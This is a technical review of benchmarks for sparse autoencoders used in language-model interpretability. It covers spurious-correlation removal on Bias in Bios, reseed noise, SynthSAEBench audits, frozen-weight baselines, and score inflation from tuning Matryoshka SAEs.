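*A_base* is the biased probe's accuracy before ablation, *A_abl* is its accuracy afterwards, and *A_oracle* is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the wanted attribute. If the biased probe starts at 0.62, ablation raises it to 0.74, and the oracle reaches 0.94, then the SAE has closed 0.12 of a 0.32 gap and scores 0.375. SHIFT's result in the table above would score 0.86 by the same formula. If an SAE mixes gender and profession in the same latents, ablating them harms both, and the score stays low or goes negative.

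Dividing by the gap makes pairs of professions easier to compare, but it also magnifies noise when the gap is small. SAEBench tests each probe on 1,000 texts. In the example, ten more correct answers would add 0.03 to the score, but they would add 0.125 if the biased probe had started at 0.86.

SCR also differs from SHIFT in how it selects latents. Karvonen and colleagues first replaced SHIFT's human reader with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its agreement with their own labels was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench omits the judge to avoid its cost and possible biases.

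This simplification is sensible, but it means that SCR needs gender labels to find the latents. Marks and colleagues had used such labels only for comparison, to see how well a method with extra information could do. SCR therefore measures whether an SAE represents gender in a few latents that don't also represent profession. The main attraction of SHIFT was that someone who had never suspected a gender bias could find it by reading the latents, and SCR doesn't test this.

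### The planted bias can run either way

A probe trained on male professors and female nurses can learn profession, gender or a mixture of the two. Which it learns depends on the language model and on how the researcher trains the probe. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues give the accuracy of their biased probes on balanced data, before ablation and after it with the best SAE they tried:

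| Model and pair | Gender before | Profession before | Gender after | Profession after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor/nurse | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect/journalist | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor/nurse | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect/journalist | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

On Pythia-70M the probes relied mostly on gender, and the experiment resembled the original SHIFT. On Gemma-2-2B they relied mostly on profession. Removing gender could improve them very little, so the researchers instead ablated profession latents to make the probe better at predicting gender. A high SCR score on Gemma in that paper therefore indicates success at removing the probe's reliance on profession, not gender. This difference may affect which SAEs do well, since a few pronouns can signal gender, while a profession shows up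 in many different words about workplaces, training and duties.

Training settings also changed the probe's bias. With a large batch size on Gemma-2-2B, the probe's gender accuracy fell below 55%, leaving almost no mixture of the two attributes to separate. A smaller batch produced a more even mixture. A high learning rate made the bias vary in both strength and direction. Karvonen and colleagues settled on a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 0.001 and five passes over the data. They chose pairs of classes on which the biased probe could reach at least 0.6 accuracy for both attributes. SAEBench makes more passes, so even these closely related versions of SCR don't create the bias in quite the same way.

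Karvonen and colleagues had a good reason for these choices, because a test with no bias to remove would be useless. But they also favoured the smaller batch because it separated SAEs better, and they raised *N* until the differences between SAEs became statistically significant. A test can separate SAEs without ranking them correctly, and SCR does badly in Chanin's audit.

### How much of SAEBench depends on the biographies

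In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compute SCR on eight pairs of classes. Four pairs come from Bias in Bios (professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, and attorney and teacher), and the other four come from Amazon product reviews. One of the two TPP datasets consists of biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. Bias in Bios is also one of the five datasets in the original version of sparse probing.

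The suite's main finding, the success of Matryoshka SAEs, is based on five metrics. Three of them (SCR, TPP and sparse probing) use both the biographies and Amazon reviews, so they are not independent confirmations. If Matryoshka training happens to suit short third-person texts about people's careers, that could raise all three scores. The other two metrics, absorption and RAVEL, use different data, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on the two shared sources. Karvonen and colleagues warn against combining the metrics into one score because their scales and noise levels differ. Counting how many metrics a method wins avoids the problem of scale, but it still counts the shared data several times.

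Recomputing the three scores without the biographies would take little work, because the software already evaluates each dataset separately. If Matryoshka kept its lead on the Amazon pairs alone, the concern about the biographies would largely disappear.

### What a method could learn from the biographies alone

Bias in Bios covers a narrow range of problems. The unwanted attribute is always gender, it has only two values, and pronouns and first names signal it directly. In the biased training sets, gender matches profession perfectly. SCR and TPP together use only 11 of the 28 occupations. A team that tuned an SAE on these tasks could improve the SAE's score by getting cleaner latents for "she", "her" and common first names. That would be overfitting if the SAE became no better at removing other misleading signals, such as a writer's dialect or the website a text came from.

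*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task is too easy to validate SHIFT because a much simpler method also solves it. The post reports that an ordinary probe, trained without an SAE on the biased data after gender-related tokens were removed, reached 92.7% accuracy on the unbiased data. An oracle probe trained on unbiased data reached 89%. The simpler method did about as well as the oracle, though its lead may mean nothing because the result came from one random seed. The method also worked less well on embeddings from a Pythia model, so the reported result uses a different model.

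In the 2024 paper on SCR, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the professor and nurse experiment on Pythia-70M. The biased probe's profession accuracy was 59%. Ablating gender latents at the embedding and in all of the layers they tested raised it to 88%, and ablating them at the embedding alone raised it to 86%. At the embedding, the model's first step, each token's representation doesn't yet depend on the words around it, so ablating latents that can only detect individual tokens produced almost all of the improvement.

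They weren't strictly necessary, though. Ablation in the later layers alone reached 84%, and a single TopK SAE at layer 4 reached 90%. Later layers can combine information from several words, so these latents might represent gender as a general concept, or they might just carry forward the fact that a token was "she". The professor and nurse task can't distinguish these possibilities, because an SAE can do well either way.

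The success of word deletion is compatible with the 2019 finding that deleting pronouns and names leaves some gender bias behind, because the tasks are quite different. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared 28 occupations, including similar ones such as physician and surgeon, and measured gaps between men and women within each. The probe here separates professors from nurses, who are easy to tell apart. Once the pronouns are gone, the remaining clues to profession are probably so much stronger than the clues to gender that the probe relies little on gender. Interpretability researchers have thus used the dataset mainly in a case where the bias is obvious, although it originally showed that bias can be subtle.

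Supporters of SHIFT can reply that deleting words only works if the researcher already knows that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT could reveal an unwanted signal that nobody had thought of. This is a strong defence of SHIFT as a method, but the biography experiment doesn't really test it, because Marks and colleagues planted the bias themselves. The defence doesn't apply to SCR, which starts from gender labels and so requires the same advance knowledge as deleting words.

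### The case for the biographies

The artificial set-up also has advantages. Because every biography has both labels, researchers can calculate how biased a probe is, how much an ablation helps and how much improvement is possible. They could seldom do this with a bias found in practice, because the unwanted signal is often unlabelled. Marks and colleagues also had reasons for making the correlation perfect. In medical data, for example, different classes may come from different sources, leaving no counterexamples. They also cite the concern that an AI system's training data might not distinguish good behaviour from behaviour that its overseers merely approve of.

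The tests are also quick, even by SAEBench's standards. SCR takes about six minutes per SAE after a 22-minute setup, and TPP takes two minutes after a five-minute setup. Reusing the same biographies makes results comparable across papers. *Decoding Dark Matter* could compare its new SAE with the 88.5% from *Sparse Feature Circuits* because both used the same professions and the same procedure. A fresh dataset for each paper would remove the risk of tuning to old tasks, but readers would no longer know whether a higher score came from a better SAE or an easier dataset.

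The Amazon reviews, which are labelled by product type and by whether the review is favourable, provide some protection against overfitting to the biographies. Reviewers express approval in many ways, so a short list of words should be a weaker substitute for an SAE on this dataset, though somebody would need to run that baseline to confirm it. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) report that their findings replicated across both datasets. However, they tested the smaller model, Pythia-70M, only on the biographies, because probes on it were poor at identifying product categories.

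Later papers can also leave the reviews out. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) presents spurious correlation removal as a practical use of its method, and its main results for that use come from the four pairs of professions.

There is much less evidence from other kinds of spurious correlation. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) studies how language models encode demographic information, including education, which at least goes beyond gender. A direct test of SCR would plant several new correlations in different kinds of text, some imperfect and some without obvious keywords, and compare the SAEs with word deletion. If SAEs that do well on the biographies also did well there, and beat word deletion, the biographies would be a reasonable substitute for broader testing.

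## Do the scores separate better autoencoders from worse ones?

Several of SAEBench's scores can separate autoencoders that differ greatly, but few can rank the closely related versions that researchers usually compare. At some settings, SCR and TPP put SAEs in the wrong order. Most of the evidence comes from the audit that Chanin published in May 2026, which uses the artificial benchmark SynthSAEBench as its ground truth. Chanin co-wrote both benchmarks, so he is criticising a suite he helped to build, but he also has an interest in readers accepting the newer one.

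The audit covers SCR, TPP, automated interpretability, RAVEL and both versions of sparse probing. It leaves out absorption, which tests for only one fault, and unlearning, which needs models tuned for chat.

### Evaluating the same autoencoder five times

Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. Since the SAE is the same each time, any spread in its scores is reseed noise.

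Suppose a researcher evaluates two equally good SAEs once each. If a score has a standard deviation of *s* across seeds, the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so Chanin uses the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 95% cut-off is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The smallest difference that counts as reliable is then

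$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. For *S* runs each, the formula is

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$$

This gives 2.27*s* for three runs and 1.46*s* for five. The audit's figures are 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, which match the formula without the 2 under the square root. Using them would mean accepting differences that are too small, so the table below follows the formula.

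| Score | Mean | *s* | One run each | Three runs each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
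| TPP, *N* = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.031 |

For TPP at *N* = 10, the threshold for single runs is larger than the score itself, so a new SAE would have to more than double the old one's score before single runs could distinguish them from reseed noise. SCR is much steadier, and at *N* = 20 the audited SAE scored 0.263 with an *s* of 0.008. Matryoshka's reported lead of at least 30% would be about 0.08 on that scale, well above the threshold of 0.031, so reseed noise can't explain it.

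Averaging can hide noise in RAVEL scores. The cause and isolation scores each have an *s* of nearly 0.02, but their average has an *s* of only 0.001. The two scores must therefore move in opposite directions, presumably because a run that changes the target attribute more often also disturbs the other attributes more often. A paper that reports only the cause score needs a difference of 0.075 to separate two autoencoders, compared with 0.004 for the average.

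These thresholds are approximate. With five runs, the true spread could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times *s*. Chanin repeated the exercise on three more SAEs, from Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The broad pattern was the same, although SCR at *N* = 500 was far noisier on GPT-2 small. Chanin warns that *s* varies by up to a factor of about two between SAEs.

A difference can be repeatable and still not carry over to other tasks. The smaller Gemma Scope SAE's lead of 0.034 on the original sparse probing benchmark, averaged over five runs each, is more than twice the 0.013 needed, but it disappeared on sae-probes. The lead must therefore depend either on the original five datasets or on how that version trains its probes. Running more seeds would have made a researcher more confident in the lead without revealing this dependence.

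### Scores during training

Chanin then trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using 1.5 billion tokens for each, and evaluated them repeatedly during training. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents. If a score measures quality, it should generally rise as an SAE trains.

Reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's average all improved, but SCR and TPP at *N* = 500 got worse. TPP rose for all four SAEs when *N* was 10 or less, and fell for all four when *N* was 50 or more. SCR fell even at *N* = 10 for the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. These rates amount to drops of about 0.09 and 0.05 over the 1.4 billion tokens after warm-up, both above the threshold for single runs.

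The SAEs may really have become worse at the task SCR measures. As an SAE trains, it might split gender among more specialised latents, so that ablating ten of them removes less of the concept. SAEBench offers a similar explanation for why wider SAEs do worse on SCR. The fall in score would then be accurate, and the mistake would be to assume that every useful property improves with training. Nobody can rule this out on a real language model, where the true features are unknown. But it is still a concern if a general measure of SAE quality gives higher scores to SAEs whose training stopped early.

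The evidence also comes from one training run per SAE on one language model. The falls at high *N* are more convincing than the falls at *N* = 10 because they appeared in all four SAEs and again in a separate set of shorter runs.

### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Most papers on SAE design compare small changes, so Chanin trained a second set of SAEs that were nearly alike. All were Matryoshka SAEs, differing only in how many nested dictionary sizes the training used at each step, from one to four. He trained each variant from three random seeds for 300 million tokens, then split the variance of each score into the parts due to the variant, the training seed, and changes from one snapshot to the next.

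In simulations with pure noise, the variant explained more than 20% of the variance less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 actual scores exceeded 20%. Four were from the reconstruction group (three measures of accuracy and the share of latents that ever fire), and the other three were sae-probes at *k* = 1 and *k* = 5 and RAVEL's average. For the original sparse probing at *k* = 1, the variant explained 5% of the variance and the training seed explained 71%. For SCR and TPP at *N* = 10, the variant explained about 10%.

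On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant came out best with each of the three seeds. Chanin points out that random choice among the four variants would produce this result more often, on about 13 scores (38%). The variance shares are better evidence than this count.

These results may instead mean that the four variants are about equally good, and that most of the scores correctly fail to separate them. The variants do differ in some respects, since reconstruction ranked them in the same order with every seed, with one nested size per step first. But the variant with two sizes scored highest on sae-probes at *k* = 5 every time. Two of the steadiest scores therefore rank different SAEs first, and the experiment can't show which ranking is right. It does show that if a team compared such variants on SCR with one training run each, the differences it found would be mostly due to chance.

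The scores also barely agree with one another when the SAEs are similar. Chanin measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the SAEs in the same order and −1 when they reverse it. The average was 0.44 for the very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones. Sparse probing at *k* = 1 correlated negatively (−0.4) with sparse probing at *k* = 10. Rankings of only four SAEs are coarse, and noisy scores would disagree anyway, so these figures don't prove that the scores measure different properties. But when SAEs are similar, a better result on one score gives little reason to expect a better result on another.

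A score can also separate SAEs consistently but rank them wrongly. Chanin calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for the first set, dividing the spread between SAEs by the jitter within each training run. Squared reconstruction error had the highest ratio, 14, although it can improve while absorption gets worse. The ratio was between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, between 3.5 and 3.9 for SCR at small *N*, and only 1.8 for automated interpretability. SCR therefore separated the SAEs better than automated interpretability did, even though it fell during training for some of them. Choosing a benchmark by how clearly it separates methods would favour reconstruction error and SCR, whether or not their rankings are correct.

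### Artificial data with known features

To find out which rankings are correct, researchers need SAEs whose true quality they can calculate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide a large set of artificial activations for this purpose. The standard version has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. With so many directions in so few dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular, so each feature overlaps a little with others. The software produces an activation as follows:

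1. It draws a random number for each feature, with some correlation between features. A feature fires if its number passes a threshold, which the designers set so that a few features fire often and most fire rarely.
2. It applies a hierarchy. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, and only one of a parent's children can fire at a time. In a real model, "dog" would need "animal" and would exclude "bird".
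3. It draws a strength *c_i* for each feature that fires and adds up the directions *d_i*, plus a constant *b*:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

About 34 features are active in a typical activation. The SAE receives only *a* and must learn the directions from it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than there are features, because they expect real language models to contain more features than any SAE has latents.

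They measure recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The software pairs each latent with a different true feature in the way that makes the total similarity as high as possible, and then averages:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\mathrm{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here *w_j* is a latent's direction, *L* is the number of latents and *N* is the number of features. A perfect match scores 1. A second score, F1, measures whether each latent fires on the same inputs as its closest feature.

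The artificial features are linear directions by construction, which is the case SAEs are built for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call the benchmark a lower-bound test. A design that fails it is very unlikely to work on a real model, but passing does not guarantee success there. The project's documentation, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, presents it as a complement to SAEBench, not a replacement.

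The benchmark reproduces some patterns from language models. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC despite poor reconstruction, and they also did well in SAEBench. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, reconstructed the activations better without learning more of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that results on the benchmark transfer to real SAEs. Reproducing known patterns supports that conclusion, but less strongly than predicting a new one would.

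Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking from the same data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained four designs on SynthSAEBench with their own settings and measured recovery by finding the most similar latent for each true feature. With 20 active latents, TopK came first at 0.64 and Matryoshka came last at 0.31, just behind BatchTopK at 0.32. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include TopK in their main comparison, but they found Matryoshka ahead of BatchTopK. The studies used different training settings and recovery measures, and either difference could explain why they disagree even though the true features are known.

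Korznikov and colleagues also built a simpler test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features fired much more often than others, all four designs captured about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mostly the ones that fired most often, while TopK recovered 43%. This supports the older complaint that good reconstruction is weak evidence about which features an SAE has found.

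### Which scores agree with the truth?

For his audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven L0 levels each, and built artificial versions of the SAEBench tasks. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. He replaced the professions in TPP with groups of four sibling features, and used pairs of features from different trees for SCR. He couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way because both need real language.

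The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC, for features common enough that he expected the SAEs to have learned them. The three settings are *k* = 1, 4 and 16 for probing, and *N* = 10, 100 and 500 for the others.

| Score | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

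SCR separates better SAEs from worse ones fairly well at *N* = 10, but by *N* = 500 the better SAEs tend to score lower. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and even at *N* = 10 it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is the most damaging result in the audit because the perfect SAE is better by construction.

One possible explanation is that a perfect SAE stores the unwanted feature in a single latent. When the software ablates ten latents, the other nine encode other features, and removing them may damage the feature that the probe needs. If an SAE spread the unwanted feature over several latents, fewer of the ten would be unrelated to it. This would also explain why the problem gets worse as *N* grows. It would mean, too, that the artificial test exaggerates the problem at *N* = 500, which is 12% of the latents in these SAEs but less than 1% in an SAE with 65,000.

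These results support some of SAEBench's choices. The correlation was still positive at *N* = 20, the setting Karvonen and colleagues used for their main results. Their batch size of 16 for the biased probe gave the highest correlation with MCC of the four sizes Chanin tried.

He then changed how often the artificial features fire and how much their strengths vary. Across these versions, SCR's correlation with MCC at *N* = 10 ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. He considers this swing too large to be sampling noise in the tasks. But each new version had only five trained SAEs, and with five SAEs a rank correlation has a standard deviation of 0.5 even when there is no relationship. The swing is still evidence against SCR, but weaker evidence than the ranking of the perfect SAE.

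The case against TPP is less clear than the near-zero correlation suggests. TPP at *N* = 10 had a correlation with MCC of between 0.65 and 0.77 in the three modified versions, compared with 0.18 in the standard version. These figures include the perfect SAE and some deliberately damaged ones. However, no TPP setting passes every test. At *N* = 10, TPP rises during training but is very noisy and doesn't track MCC on the standard data. At *N* = 500, it is steadier and tracks MCC but falls during training. Chanin recommends against both TPP and SCR, which is sensible for anyone who needs a single measure of quality.

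Sparse probing has the best record, but its scores saturate. At *k* = 16, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, while their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Accuracy ranked the SAEs in roughly the right order, but the differences in accuracy were tiny.

The comparison also mixes quality with L0. As more latents fire, MCC usually rises or levels off, while F1 usually falls. A score that rises with L0 could therefore correlate with MCC without measuring how well an SAE has learned the features. Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1. Comparing different designs at the same L0 would be a stricter test.

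### Damaged autoencoders

A simpler check for real language models is to damage an SAE on purpose. Chanin took the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder, so each latent still fired on the same text but had another latent's direction. He also built an SAE with random weights and adjusted it to have the same L0. The table gives the scores at *k* = 5 for probing and *N* = 10 for SCR and TPP, averaged over three runs on a reduced set of tasks.

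| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Automated interpretability | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder left both probing and automated interpretability scores unchanged, because these metrics depend only on when latents fire. That is acceptable for using latents as detectors but a serious gap for editing a model, since a shuffled decoder would make every edit push the activations in the wrong direction.

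RAVEL and SCR clearly detected the damage. Chanin says TPP did too, but TPP scores for the original SAE varied so much that his formula requires a drop of at least 0.048 with three runs each, and the measured drop was 0.042.

This complicates his advice to drop SCR and TPP. Without them, RAVEL and reconstruction are the only audited scores that depend on the decoder, and SAEBench's RAVEL data work only with Gemma-2-2B. A team studying another model would have to find another editing test or rely on reconstruction to notice a broken decoder.

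The random SAE scored lower than the original on everything, but a reader could mistake its 0.745 on sae-probes for a modest success if a paper didn't report the random baseline.

### Autoencoders trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained their SAEs normally and randomised the language model instead. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had entirely random weights, and another kept only the trained token embeddings. Another language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and judged, from the description alone, whether marked words in a passage made the latent fire.

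In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The metric could still detect some differences, because scores fell close to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. The gap was wider in the smaller models, which fits an earlier finding that the scores separate trained from random one-layer models.

A likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about which word it has received. An SAE can then learn a latent for "Tuesday", which a judge can describe accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each latent responded to, and their results support this explanation. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers than in earlier ones, while in random models they responded to only one or a few throughout. High interpretability scores can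 therefore come from latents that are easy to describe but reflect nothing the model has learned.

Karvonen and colleagues defended TPP against a similar result by arguing that researchers shouldn't compare its scores across models. The same defence could apply to automated interpretability, because a score that fails to separate a trained model from a random one might still correctly rank two SAEs on the trained model, which is what SAEBench is for. Heap and colleagues don't test this, and they describe the common metrics as useful but insufficient. Their results are a problem mainly for papers that cite a high score as proof that an SAE has found something the model learned.

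### Autoencoders with frozen parts

That defence doesn't apply to the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, who compared SAEs on the same trained model. In one version they froze the decoder at random values and trained the rest of the SAE, and in another they did the same with the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

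They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. The results for each frozen version use the random starting values that the researchers chose for their main comparison.

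| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, *k* = 1 | Probing, *k* = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly on RAVEL. The 0.73 for RAVEL comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 on probing. The interpretability figure comes from a single run on 200 latents per SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

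"Match" is also too strong for the wider results. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 RAVEL comparisons. Three seeds per SAE are too few to establish that the scores are equal in the remaining comparisons.

RAVEL averages its cause and isolation scores, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely better than that. At the other two layers, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, and the scores are similar mostly because none of the edits worked well.

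The soft-frozen result is harder to dismiss, but the constraint still lets latents learn a great deal. A latent can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction and still reach 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction, and conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions. But a latent can be useful without matching a feature exactly. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, and the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68.

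This helps to explain why these SAEs do well while Chanin's random one fails. Chanin trained neither the encoder nor the decoder of his random SAE, whereas Korznikov and colleagues always let one adapt to the other. When they freeze the decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, which is all that probing and automated interpretability measure. Chanin's shuffled SAE had a trained encoder and a trained decoder, but the two no longer matched, so its edits failed.

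The two studies' results agree where they tested something similar. Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE with a frozen random encoder had a probing accuracy at *k* = 5 that was 0.118 below that of the fully trained SAE. Chanin's random SAE was 0.114 below the original. Whether the encoder is trainable doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because the soft-frozen SAE had a trainable encoder and still scored only 0.723.

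Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that SAEs may represent concepts in groups of latents, so that tests of single latents miss what training adds. They reply that even when the tests used five latents, the best frozen version trailed the trained SAE by only 3 to 8%. But for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12, the gap grew from 0.2% with one latent to 6.2% with five, which gives the objection some support. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three frozen versions alongside it and report the gap on each metric. This would roughly quadruple the training time, which was about 12 hours per SAE on their hardware.

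## What happens when autoencoders are tuned against the suite?

The audits scored finished SAEs, but developers usually run the same suite many times while developing one. They change something, such as the activation function, the weight of a loss term, the width, L0 or the number of nested dictionaries, and keep the change if the scores rise.

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench partly for tuning autoencoders against it. In Chanin's audit, training an SAE with 32,768 latents on 300 million tokens took about three hours on one high-end graphics card, and scoring it took 20 to 40 minutes for each of SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. At that rate, 20 versions take about 60 hours to train and about 10 more to score on one of these metrics.

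Tuning is reasonable, since developers have no theory for choosing how many nested dictionaries to use. It becomes a problem when they choose a version by its score and then report the same score as evidence that the version is good.

### The best of twenty equal autoencoders

If a team scores 20 equally good SAEs once each, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the best score will on average be too high by

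$$\sigma \cdot 20\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{19}\,dz \;\approx\; 1.87\,\sigma$$

Here φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of drawing a value below *z*. With the reseed noise that Chanin measured, the inflation is about 0.015 for SCR at *N* = 10 and 0.039 for TPP at *N* = 50. His SAE averaged 0.094 on TPP at that setting, so selection alone would produce an apparent improvement of about 40%. On sae-probes at *k* = 5, the inflation would be 0.004.

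Most of this inflation comes from the first few attempts. The best of five scores 1.16σ too high on average, and the best of 100 scores 2.51σ too high. Significance tests that ignore the selection will also produce too many false positives. If the team knew σ exactly and compared its winner with one equally good baseline at the usual 95% threshold, it would declare the winner better about 21% of the time, instead of 2.5%.

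Real tuning departs from these assumptions. The inflation is smaller if every SAE is scored on the same random draw of texts, because some of the error is then common to all 20 and cancels out. It is also smaller if one version really is much better than the rest. But SAEBench's metrics are designed to be deterministic, so rerunning the winner with the same seed returns the same lucky score, and the noise stays hidden.

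Training-seed variation adds to the spread. If it were as large as the reseed noise, the total standard deviation would be 1.41 times as large, and the inflation on SCR would rise from 0.015 to 0.021. Training-seed variation can be a large part of the total. Among Chanin's closely related Matryoshka SAEs, the training seed explained 68% of the variance in SCR at *N* = 20.

Scoring the winning autoencoder again with new evaluation seeds removes the luck due to the original evaluation seeds. Removing the luck due to the training seeds requires training the same recipe again with new ones. Neither check detects overfitting to the suite's datasets.

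### Matryoshka autoencoders

The developers of Matryoshka SAEs started from a known fault, absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE to reconstruct each activation several times, using only its first *m* latents each time:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

(The full loss has a small extra term.) In the main experiment, *m* takes five values from 2,048 to 65,536. If the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "short" without the "short" latent, so keeping the S latent inactive on that word now increases the loss.

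Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data with 20 known features. An ordinary SAE's general latents stopped firing whenever a more specific latent fired, while the Matryoshka SAE's latents kept firing and closely matched the true feature directions. On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

The diagnosis didn't determine the remaining settings, so the team chose them by comparing scores:

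| Alternative tried | Scores that improved | Scores that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each level's loss by its number of new latents | Language-model loss | Absorption, SCR |
| Block gradients between levels | Absorption at low L0 | Loss recovered, sparse probing, SCR |
| Three levels instead of five | Loss recovered | Absorption, SCR |
| Ten levels instead of five | Absorption, slightly | Loss recovered, automated interpretability |
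| Random level sizes instead of fixed ones | None clearly | SCR and sparse probing, slightly |

The team rejected all five. SCR counted against four of them, and it is one of the two metrics that Chanin now advises against. The appendix on these experiments doesn't mention repeated training seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The experiments and the main comparison with other designs both used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Two of the four authors, Karvonen and Nanda, also co-wrote SAEBench, and the baselines came from its collection. That helped make the comparison fair, but it also means the main results include no language tasks that the team had held out from tuning.

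The gain from picking the best of several noisy scores is still far too small to explain the main result. The table and the random-size experiments cover about eight designs, including the standard one. If all eight were equally good, picking the highest scorer would add about 0.011 to SCR at *N* = 20, while Matryoshka's lead is roughly 0.08. The gap in absorption is larger still. Overfitting to one model is harder to rule out. The SCR advantage disappeared on Pythia-160M. That would happen if the team had fitted the design to Gemma, but SAEBench's explanation that the smaller model has less to disentangle is at least as plausible.

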